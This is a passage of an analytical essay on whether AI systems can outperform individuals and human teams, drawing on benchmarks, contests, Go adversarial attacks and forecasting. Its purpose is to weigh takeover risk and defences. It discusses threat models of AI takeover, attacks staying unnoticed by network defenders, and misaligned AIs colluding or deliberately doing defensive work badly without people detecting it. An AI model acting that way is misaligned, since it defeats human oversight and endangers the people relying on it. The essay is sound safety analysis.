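where P is the AI's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, if h is 16 hours and b is 1, the AI should complete 80% of four-hour tasks, half of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

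The people in this comparison are professionals who work alone and have about five years' relevant experience on average. METR doesn't look for the best in the world. They have never seen the project before, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. An AI with a 16-hour horizon fails half the time at tasks that take such a person 16 hours. It may be extremely useful, but it doesn't meet the individual standard on those tasks.

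A longer horizon isn't evidence that an AI is catching up with teams either, because METR deliberately leaves out work that is easy to split. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its tasks are more like fixing a complicated program in which every repair reveals a new fault. The results therefore hardly reflect a company's advantage over one person, which is greatest on tasks that can be divided.

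The newest values have also reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

Differences between the people who set the times add further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 16-hour horizon could then really be about 7 or 37 hours. The trend is much more reliable, because the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

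Some tenfold increases in an AI's time horizon are much harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours.

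In November 2026 METR published results from new tasks, some much longer and some more open-ended than the old ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI research depends on are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

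Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests. METR's measurements can still be right, because its original tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The difference is a good reason not to read a 16-hour horizon as two days of an ordinary employee's work.

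### Contests against teams

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students share one computer for five hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 world finals, using the same problem sheets and time limit as the students. The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11 (AI News, *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals*). Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had solved 10, which would have placed it second among the university teams. The organisers supervised both systems, but neither formally competed alongside the students (VentureBeat, *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition*).

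OpenAI entered something like a team, in which GPT-5 solved 11 problems and an experimental model solved the last one after nine submissions. The two sides had the same time limit but were still unequal, because three students with one keyboard can try far fewer approaches at once than a set of AI models can.

OpenAI therefore beat the best of these teams by one problem. But three students are not the strongest group of human experts that could be organised, which might be 30 professional programmers with a computer each. Extra people would probably help more on the contest as a whole than on any single problem, because they could divide the 12 problems among themselves and check one another's programs.

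Epoch AI's 2025 contest shows how much the choice of human opponent can change the conclusion. Epoch AI invited about 40 strong mathematics students and subject experts to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and split them into eight teams. Each team had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems based on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths questions. The teams could use the internet and write programs, but they couldn't use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team.

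Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini solved more problems than the average human team, but fewer than the best teams or all the teams combined. o4-mini solved five problems (22%), while the average team solved 19%. The best teams solved six (about 26%), and the teams together solved eight (35%). At least one team also solved every problem that o4-mini solved.

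Pooling the answers of eight teams raised the human score by a factor of only about 1.8, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.3 in the earlier output model. If each team had had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, together they would have solved about 81%. The teams mostly solved the same problems, so adding more similar teams would probably have helped little.

Epoch AI thinks 35% slightly overstates human ability, because eight teams had eight attempts at each problem and o4-mini had one. On the other hand, no team had an expert in all four advanced subjects, and people might have improved considerably with more time. A single well-chosen team with a week to work might have solved more problems than all eight did in an afternoon. o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite one.

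Newer models have long since overtaken o4-mini, so the contest is now more useful for measuring people than AI. An AI that solves 40% of such problems would beat all 40 participants under the contest's conditions, but it might not beat the world's number theorists.

### Research

Research projects take longer than contests and often have no answer key. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for computing. The agents could use the internet but couldn't find the human authors' results. The human authors then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

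One paper scored 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the other scored 1, a "strong reject". The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no help, but the papers failed because of the agents' poor judgement. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious weaknesses, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

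The human authors, seven on one paper and four on the other, had worked on their questions for months. A team of four given six days might also have written a paper that deserved rejection. The human authors knew they were grading papers written by an AI, and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this. They tested only two papers, but they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failures. The results are good evidence that mid-2026 agents couldn't do this kind of work in a week, but weaker evidence of how far they were behind a team with the same deadline.

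Opus 4.8 did much better on research where success was easy to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which agents tried to train small AI models out of ten bad habits, such as deceiving users or agreeing with whatever they believe. Five agents worked on each habit for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested them on public benchmarks, shared the scores and tried again.

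For comparison, 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the habits. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

Chen and colleagues caution that this isn't a direct comparison. The researchers never saw how well their ideas worked, so they couldn't correct a bad guess, while the agents could learn from every result. The agents' winning method was also the best of roughly 150, and the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. The 28 researchers didn't work as a team. Five of them working together, given two days and the same computers and running scores as the agents, might have done much better, and that would have tested the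 team standard.

Such a human team would cost far more than the agents. Anthropic paid its researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computers used for training. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, which would pay for less than six and a half hours of one researcher's time. An AI might replace a research team on this kind of problem even if it could never beat the team under equal conditions.

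Since the same model did both jobs, the difference between these two studies probably comes mostly from the tasks. In Anthropic's project, people had already decided what counted as success, and the agents could check their progress every time they trained a model. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had to decide themselves which experiments would answer the question and when a result was good enough.

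Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in a report dated 5 November 2026 that AI development there was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that this estimate is based on well-specified tests and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Even if the estimate is right, it describes people working with AI, so it doesn't show that the AI could do the work without them.

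### Tests with and without a defender

In all these contests, people tried to do a task better than the AI, but nobody tried to stop it.

| Test | Human side | Time and tools for the humans | Human result | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO, 2026 | 666 students, each alone | Nine hours over two days, no computers | Seven perfect scores | Perfect scores for two models, according to their makers |
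| AtCoder algorithm division, 2026 | 12 top programmers, each alone | Seven hours | 4,300 points for the best | 8,300 points |
| Political persuasion, 2026 | 56 elite debaters, each alone | 14-minute chats, about eight hours of paid research | Opinions moved by 8.3 points | 4.6 points more |
| ICPC, 2025 | Teams of three students | Five hours, one computer per team | 11 of 12 problems for the best team | 12 of 12 |
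| FrontierMath contest, 2025 | Eight teams of four or five | Four and a half hours, internet but no AI | 19% on average, 35% combined | 22% |
| Unpublished research papers, 2026 | Teams of four and seven | Months | Papers submitted to a leading conference | Two rejections |
| Training methods for safer AI, 2026 | 28 researchers, each alone | Up to eight hours, no chance to revise | Behind on all seven problems | Ahead on all seven |

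Some computer security contests are closer to a real conflict. In a capture-the-flag contest, teams compete to break into computers and find hidden pieces of text called flags. In the most common form, every team attacks the same prepared machines and can't interfere with the others, so an AI that beats human teams has shown much the same thing as one that wins at the ICPC. In the attack-and-defence form, each team also has to keep its own machines running while the others attack them. Winning this form would be better evidence about whether an AI could take over, because the human teams could notice what the AI was doing and change their defences. But the AI would still face only a few dozen people, who had agreed to obey the rules and couldn't disconnect its computers.

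The UK AI Security Institute tests AI on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Completing all 32 steps is difficult, but it doesn't show that an AI outperformed a person, because the 20 hours are only an estimate of the work involved. The estimate also doesn't show how quickly a team could finish. A team might save little time if each step depends on access gained in the previous one, or a lot if its members can search different machines at once.

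The estimate also doesn't show how the AI would do against people defending the network. Suppose an attacker had a 5% chance of being noticed at each of the 32 steps. It would complete the attack unnoticed about 19% of the time, or about 3% of the time if the chance were 10% at each step. These figures are invented, and real defenders might miss an alarm or react too late. Still, an AI that could finish an undefended attack ten times as fast as any human expert could do worse against a defended network than a slower, quieter attacker. Real intrusions involve defenders, but nobody controls the conditions well enough to compare the AI with a human attacker.

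## Tests of AI against people with tools and time

Most of the people in those contests worked without AI, but people resisting a takeover could use it. Some critics of takeover arguments think this would greatly reduce or remove the AI's advantage.

### The objection from human tools

Grace describes "human level" as a moving target. An AI agent making pictures in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps barely faster than a person in 2022 using an image generator. If people keep receiving each new ability as a tool, AI agents may never gain an overwhelming lead at important tasks.

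Grace lists three advantages that agents might keep over people with tools. Some abilities may be impossible to build without also producing an agent. An agent can fit every step to the final goal, whereas a tool that handles one step works without information about that goal. People also use their own mental abilities more smoothly than they use tools, though she expects this to matter mainly in short, unimportant tasks. For example, someone who is quick at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone making a large investment has time to use a calculator.

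She concludes only that a smaller gap would make any loss of human control slower and easier to prevent. But she expects agents to have a substantial advantage in fast-changing strategic situations, which would include a sudden takeover.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but remained tools rather than becoming rivals to people. On this view, it makes little sense to compare AI with people who don't have it. They present the idea as a description of current AI, a prediction about future AI and a recommendation about how to treat it. The prediction depends partly on the recommendation, because AI will remain a tool only if people don't give it wide authority to act alone.

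*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) distinguishes AIs with short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, from AIs that plan strategies over years. A takeover would require a long-term AI, but its opponents would be people using powerful short-term AIs. Barak and Edelman expect a firm run entirely by AI to have little advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, because the world becomes unpredictable beyond a certain point in the future. Weather models, for example, predict much better than simple averages a few days ahead, but not a few months ahead.

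The essay supports this with scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, while doctors had scored about 1.2 above it but earned a third as much. If processing information were the key to leadership, companies would presumably choose cleverer leaders. The scores are weak evidence about AI because they cover only the human range, and companies also look for experience and contacts. An AI also might not need a ten-year forecast to take over, since it could revise its plan every day. One commenter on the essay adds that the AI has to find only one plan that gives it a significant advantage.

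Barak and Edelman also thought long-term AIs would be hard to train by trial and error. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, about 37% of attempts get through 100 actions, but only 0.004% get through 1,000. Developers have since trained agents to complete software tasks that take people many hours, so this obstacle was less severe than it looked in 2022. Most of those tasks would count as short-term under Barak and Edelman's definition, because someone can check the finished program.

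In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that preparation could protect people even from superintelligent agents. He expects AI developers to produce many specialised services, including security services, before anyone needs to build such an agent. He distinguishes Bostrom's superpowers, which require a lead over everyone else, from "supercapabilities", which are enormous only by present standards. An AI that could design a dangerous virus in an afternoon would have a supercapability, but it would not have a superpower if other systems could design and distribute a vaccine just as quickly.

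Drexler proposes running simulated contests between attackers and defenders, giving the defenders far more resources. People would then deploy the defences that worked, monitor what potential attackers could physically do, and intervene when necessary. He points out that some practical operating systems already have mathematically provable security, but such proofs don't cover a technician who gives away a password. Drexler describes his proposal as an abstract sketch, and its order of events looks doubtful because by 2026 companies were selling general-purpose agents without anything like these defences in place.

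Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a similar argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In one of AI 2027's two endings, misaligned AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons. Buterin points out that the same ending has cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, so the defenders should have extraordinary technology as well. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters. He also suggests giving people AIs that run on their own computers and are loyal to them. He concedes that some of his countermeasures would be unrealistic on a short timeline today, but the scenario assumes a world with far more advanced technology.

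Bostrom's fixed baselines leave out such improvements. Suppose an AI starts with a thousandth of its opponents' ability and improves tenfold a year. It would catch up in three years if the opponents didn't improve, and in nearly six if their ability tripled every year. If they improved as fast as the AI, it would never catch up.

The objection assumes both that people can improve on what an AI does alone and that they will have AI about as good as the attacker's. The history of chess supports one of these claims much more strongly than the other.

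### Chess and the end of useful advice

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a year after losing their first match (Fortune, 2018). According to Verdict, Kasparov then introduced "advanced chess", in which each side is a person working with a chess program. In 1998 he drew 3–3 in an advanced chess match with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The programs apparently removed much of his advantage.

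In 2005 two American amateurs running three computers won an online chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had programs. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov credited their skill at directing the programs, and concluded that a weak player with a good process could beat a strong player with a worse one. Barak and Edelman write that human-computer teams consistently beat programs alone in tournaments during the 1990s and 2000s. People could therefore still improve on the programs' play for years after the programs had surpassed every individual player.

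A program is superhuman at chess if it beats every human player. Yudkowsky calls it *efficient* only at the later stage when human advice can't improve its play. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to you, in some field, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. Similarly, share prices are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict whether they will be too high or too low next month.

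If an AI is efficient in its beliefs and actions, you can't predict that its estimates will be too high or too low, and you can't think of a strategy that would achieve its goals better than the one it chose. A plan for stopping such an AI therefore can't rely on it overlooking something obvious to a person.

People disagree about when chess programs became efficient. Human-computer teams were still winning tournaments against programs in 2014, but began to lose their advantage around 2016. Barak and Edelman know of no major advanced-chess tournament since Google DeepMind released AlphaZero, its self-taught program, in 2017. They presume that the humans on the teams would have been unnecessary. Arbital says that chess programs are not efficient relative to the best human players, because a move that looks like a mistake may actually be a mistake.

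The date when human advice stopped helping chess programs depends on how strict the test is. Suppose a grandmaster overrules a program 20 times and is right five times. The program made five mistakes that a person could see, but overruling it probably made its play worse overall. Advice therefore stops helping on average before programs stop making mistakes that people can recognise. If the test is whether advice helps on average, the second half of the 2010s is a reasonable date for chess, about 20 years after Deep Blue's victory.

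Human advice remained useful in chess for two decades, but that period could be much shorter in other fields. In hacking or military planning, it could be less than two years. OpenAI's programming system narrowly lost to the best human in one AtCoder division in 2025 and won easily a year later.

Chess may also make human advice look less useful than it would be elsewhere. Two very strong players can nearly always force a draw, so a person who finds slightly better moves may gain nothing. In correspondence chess, where players can use programs and have days to think, the top games almost always end in draws. Grace points out that an AI can far surpass people only at tasks with enough room for improvement. A real conflict might offer much more room than chess does.

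Chess ratings still show how far ahead programs are of people without tools. In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, Stafford gives Magnus Carlsen's peak rating as 2882 and says the best programs are above 3600. By the standard rating formula, Carlsen at his peak would score less than 2% of the points against a program rated 3600. This is a rough guide, because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs. If Carlsen could run the same program, the result would probably be a draw.

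Chess therefore weakens the claim that people will always add something to AI, but not the claim that people with equally good AI can defend themselves. They may even do better by not overriding the AI's choices. A chess player can safely defer to a program because it has no stake in who wins, but someone following an AI's military advice would have to trust its goals as well as its ability.

An AI also doesn't need to be efficient to be dangerous. A commenter on the Arbital page argues that nothing fundamental about safety changes when an AI becomes smarter than people in every way. Generals have won wars despite making errors that their opponents could see. Efficiency is a poor threshold for deciding whether an AI could win, though it is useful for deciding whether human advice still helps.

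### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

Go provides the best evidence that people with tools can beat an AI far stronger than any individual. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a freely available program that plays better than any professional. They trained a second AI solely to beat KataGo, by having it play repeatedly against a copy that didn't learn from its defeats. This second AI won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

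Amateurs could beat the attacking program at Go, but it beat KataGo by getting KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones, a mistake that a competent person would have avoided.

People could also learn to exploit the weakness that computers had found. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help during play. He beat other superhuman programs the same way.

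A small research group with computers and time defeated KataGo, which had seemed to pass both the individual and team standards, at least for teams without computers. Searching by machine helped the group enormously. If the best-member model is right, adding thousands of professional players would have helped very little. People can contribute much more by organising a search for mistakes than by voting on moves, as the crowds did against Kasparov and Carlsen.

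Repairing the weakness has been difficult. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested three defences. Newly trained attackers won 91% of games against a version of KataGo that its developers had trained on examples of the attack, 81% against a version that the researchers trained against a series of new attackers, and 78% against a Go program that they built with a different type of neural network. Most of the effective attacks still used some form of the ring.

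This result supports both sides of the argument. It shows that an AI can perform extremely well on average and still have a weakness that people can find and exploit. But the AIs that people rely on for defence may have similar weaknesses, and an attacking AI could search for them too. Several Go programs from different groups shared this weakness, so using several suppliers might not help.

The real world also allows many more kinds of action than a board game. Pelrine knew that KataGo would keep playing by the rules and couldn't rewrite itself or attack his computer. In the real world, an AI that noticed people exploiting its mistakes might avoid those situations or ask another AI for help. But people defending against it would also have options that Go doesn't allow, such as cutting off the electricity.

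### Forecasting

In an attempted AI takeover, the AI and the people defending against it would need to predict each other's actions. Forecasting is also unusually good for comparing individuals with groups, because averaging independent forecasts is a simple and effective way to combine people's judgement.

In ForecastBench, a test from the Forecasting Research Institute, AIs and people estimate the probability of events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in an AI's training data. The test measures their errors with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

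In October 2025 the institute reported scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best AI model it had tested. AI models had already overtaken ordinary members of the public. Extending the trend in a straight line, the institute estimated that AI would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

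The superforecasters' score came from the median of their forecasts, so GPT-4.5 was compared with a group. This is closer to the team standard than to the individual standard. But superforecasters working as a team could argue, divide up the research and build statistical models, and might do better than the median of their separate forecasts.

AI has also risen quickly in tournaments. A system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, and an AI won the Cup in 2026. The winner outscored every other entrant, which meets the individual standard for that set of questions, but it may not have outscored the entrants' combined forecast, which usually beats nearly all of them. Luck also matters, because a tournament has a limited number of questions and somebody will do well on them by chance.

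An AI that beats every forecaster may still benefit from human advice. Suppose an AI and a group of people both estimate a number without any consistent bias, and the people's typical error is twice the AI's. The best weighted average gives some weight to the people whenever the correlation between the two sets of errors is below 0.5. The general condition is

r < a / h

where r is the correlation, a is the AI's typical error and h is the people's. If r is 0.2, the best average gives the people one-seventh of the weight and reduces the mean squared error by about 9%. If r is 0.6, the people's estimates don't help at all. An AI forecaster thus becomes efficient not simply by being more accurate than people, but by already taking into account whatever they know.

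This is also why a defender might want both people and several different AIs as forecasters, even if one AI has the best record. If the AIs all learned from similar data, their errors may be so similar that adding more of them would help little.

These results can test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not be able to meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls such predictions already false or soon to be false, and suggests that their essay may age as badly as earlier confidence about chess.

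The tournament victory is evidence against the prediction about forecasting, but it isn't conclusive. Metaculus questions cover many subjects besides geopolitics, and a small lead over individuals may not be meaningful. A tournament of separate entrants also doesn't test the most important part of the prediction, which concerns teams with tools. If an AI clearly beat a well-organised team of superforecasters who could use ordinary software, the prediction would be wrong on its strongest reading.

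The persuasion prediction looks weaker because AI has already outperformed professional canvassers at getting people to give away part of a bonus. But the canvassers worked alone, and giving £1 to charity is a small sacrifice that many people would not consider against their interests.

There may also be limits to how much anyone can improve at forecasting. Barak and Edelman cite advice from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, to concentrate on questions that are too hard for rules of thumb but not too unpredictable for any method to work. If much of politics is unpredictable, even a vastly more intelligent AI might forecast elections only slightly better than a good team. It could still have a large advantage in a conflict, because acting quickly and hiding its plans can matter more than making long-range forecasts.

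### People working with AI

Experiments in other fields show that people working with a good AI don't reliably do better than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), combined results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did about 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

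In one of the experiments, people identified birds from pictures with 81% accuracy, an AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, an AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The bird experts presumably knew when to trust the AI, whereas the people judging reviews often overruled it when it was right.

Across the experiments, combining people with AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. The takeover debate is mostly about cases where the AI is better. Combinations also did worse on making decisions than on creating things such as text or images. A defender deciding whether an alarm is real may therefore get less from working with AI than an engineer using it to write security software.

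The experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older AI systems. People had little time to learn how to work with them, unlike the amateurs who won the 2005 chess tournament. The team standard concerns the best organised group, and an average of badly designed combinations of people and AI doesn't show how well the best one could do.

Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) asked 50 doctors to diagnose difficult cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% scored by doctors with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers had written GPT-4's instructions carefully, while the doctors received no training in how to use it, so some of this difference might disappear with practice.

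In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI produced solutions about 0.24 standard deviations better, individuals with AI about 0.37 better, and pairs with AI about 0.39 better. One person with AI therefore did at least as well as a pair without it, and adding a second person when AI was available improved the average very little.

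The teams in this study were pairs who worked for a day on consumer products, a much smaller effort than a country's defense, which involves thousands of people. Still, the study suggests that tools can let one person perform as well as a small team, which would help defenders who can't assemble enough experts. It also suggests that the benefits of AI and teamwork partly overlap, so adding them together would overstate what defenders gain from both.

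### Late or unreliable defences

A useful tool can exist somewhere in the world and still not reach defenders in time. In a comment on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Yudkowsky asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions encouraged by chatbots before such delusions became a problem. He had not yet read Buterin's essay, and one missing product doesn't show that governments would ignore a threat to everyone. But defences often arrive late because nobody wants to pay for them until the harm is obvious.

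Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, agrees that people could block any particular attack with enough preparation, but he doubts they would have the time or independence to prepare. In the scenario, the leading American company's AI is already more capable than its rivals and trusted by the government when the danger becomes serious. He thinks a rival six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger AI could find an attack that the weaker one hadn't considered.

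Another commenter, Tom Davidson, replies that a six-month lead may not matter so much if building the infrastructure for a takeover takes years. Defenders could copy many of the leader's advances before the leader had enough factories and robots. The second-best AI would therefore be more useful if manufacturing were slow. A six-month lead is far more dangerous in hacking, where an attack may take days, than in building an army.

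Kokotajlo also argues that surviving an attack doesn't guarantee keeping control. Even if France protected its power grid from hacking, it would still have to face a robot army built by the economies of the United States and China. Air filters might prevent extinction but not takeover. This argument works well against some of Buterin's proposals. It is weaker against his wish to keep police and military systems under many separate authorities, which would make such an army harder to assemble.

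A more basic problem is that defenders may get their tools from the AI they need protection from. Abram Demski, commenting on the same post, points out that in AI 2027 the best AIs all belong to one coalition, which could withhold an important defence or produce a poor one. Once people can no longer improve on an AI's work, they may also be unable to tell when it is doing that work badly on purpose, and human-AI teams depend almost entirely on the AI's loyalty.

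Davidson suggests that a company test its AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and asking human experts for their own list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company should become suspicious. Kokotajlo doubts this would work, because experts disagree about which projects are best, so an omission would prove little. He compares this to the public's difficulty in judging whether OpenAI is neglecting reforms to its governance or has different priorities.

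The test would work much better where people can check an answer more easily than they can find it. Barak and Edelman note that discovering quantum mechanics took thousands of years of science, but undergraduates can now learn it. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, so people don't have to trust whoever wrote it. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thinks a superintelligence could still exploit faults in the checking software or in people's understanding of what the proof shows. That might be true, but defenders could at least choose simple tools and checking programs that predate the AI. People have no similar way to check advice on whether to trust another government.

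Lukas Finnveden expects misaligned superintelligences to cooperate against humans, as Karnofsky assumed. Davidson replies that one of them might do better by exposing the others for a reward, since courts and other institutions make human promises more credible. Neither outcome is certain. Buterin's second-strongest AI is valuable only if it is loyal, or if its owners can offer it enough to betray the strongest one.

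The Go attack took a long search against a fixed copy of KataGo, and the researchers could lose any number of games while they learned. People facing a takeover might get only one attempt. Their best chance would be to search beforehand, since developers already have copies of their own models and can test them for as long as they like. They might not need to repair every weakness they found, because a persistent mistake in a misaligned AI would be useful to the people trying to stop it, as long as the AIs guarding their own networks didn't make the same mistake.

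## Whether many copies of an AI work as a team

A million copies of an AI would have some advantages over a million human colleagues. They all start with the same skills, and one copy can send another a long report in seconds. They don't need pay or promotion, which removes some common reasons for colleagues to keep information to themselves. But copies of one model are also much more alike than the members of a human team, so if one overlooks something, the others may well overlook it too.

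### Shared errors

If one copy of an AI has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem and 1,000 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. This is like 1,000 people each guessing a three-digit code at random. If every copy fails for the same reason, the extra attempts add nothing, just as 1,000 people who all guess 123 have no better chance than one.

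Real copies probably fall between these extremes. A simple model assumes some chance, s, that the problem lies in a blind spot common to every copy, so that no number of attempts would solve it. Otherwise the attempts are independent. If p is the overall chance that a single copy succeeds, the chance that at least one of n copies does is

P = (1 − s) × (1 − (1 − p / (1 − s))^n)

The table shows the results when p is 0.1%.

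| Chance of a shared blind spot | 1 copy | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 43% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A single copy does equally well in every row, so a tester can't work out from its success rate alone how much a million copies would add. If the chance of a blind spot is 90%, a thousand copies are 100 times as likely to succeed as one, but the next 999,000 add almost nothing.

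The model also assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences. That is roughly true of a failed proof on a private computer, but not of a failed attempt to break into a guarded network, which might alert the staff. If each attempt is as likely to raise the alarm as to succeed, the chance of succeeding before the alarm goes off never exceeds 50%, however many copies try.

Shared blind spots also make checking less useful. If one reviewer misses 10% of the faults in a program, an equally good second reviewer with unrelated weaknesses would reduce that to 1%, but one who misses exactly the same faults would leave it at 10%.

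People also tend to fail on the same problems. The eight human teams in Epoch AI's FrontierMath contest together solved far fewer problems than they would have if their results had been independent. But those people had different teachers, while copies of one model have had identical training. Kellin Pelrine's trick of surrounding a ring of stones would have worked on a thousand copies of the same Go program as well as on one. Developers can make copies less alike by giving them different instructions, tools or information, but this may not remove a weakness that comes from training.

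### Groups of agents in experiments

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison of groups with single agents in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. Each model worked either alone or in a group of up to four agents. The agents in a group worked separately while a program joined their answers together, debated as equals, reported to a coordinator, or reported to a coordinator but also had some direct contact with each other.

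The experiment covered 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. Each group had the same total number of working steps as the single agent, so the agents in a group of four had, on average, a quarter as many steps each.

| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with the best kind of group | Change with the worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
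| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to one agent's success rate, so the best groups in financial analysis succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for a single agent. Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of group, working together barely changed performance (−0.3%).

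The two extreme results fit the distinction between divisible and indivisible tasks. In the financial work, one agent could read company filings while another followed news about regulation and a third looked at the effect on operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to do these jobs in turn and usually didn't get far enough into any of them. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting it. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which all the agents could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between them used up effort they needed for planning.

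Agents that worked separately did worst overall. They succeeded 37% of the time on average, compared with 47% for a single agent, because nobody compared their answers or corrected mistakes that several of them had made. Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17-fold in these groups but only about fourfold in groups with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that poor coordination caused, not how often tasks failed. Groups failed tasks about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

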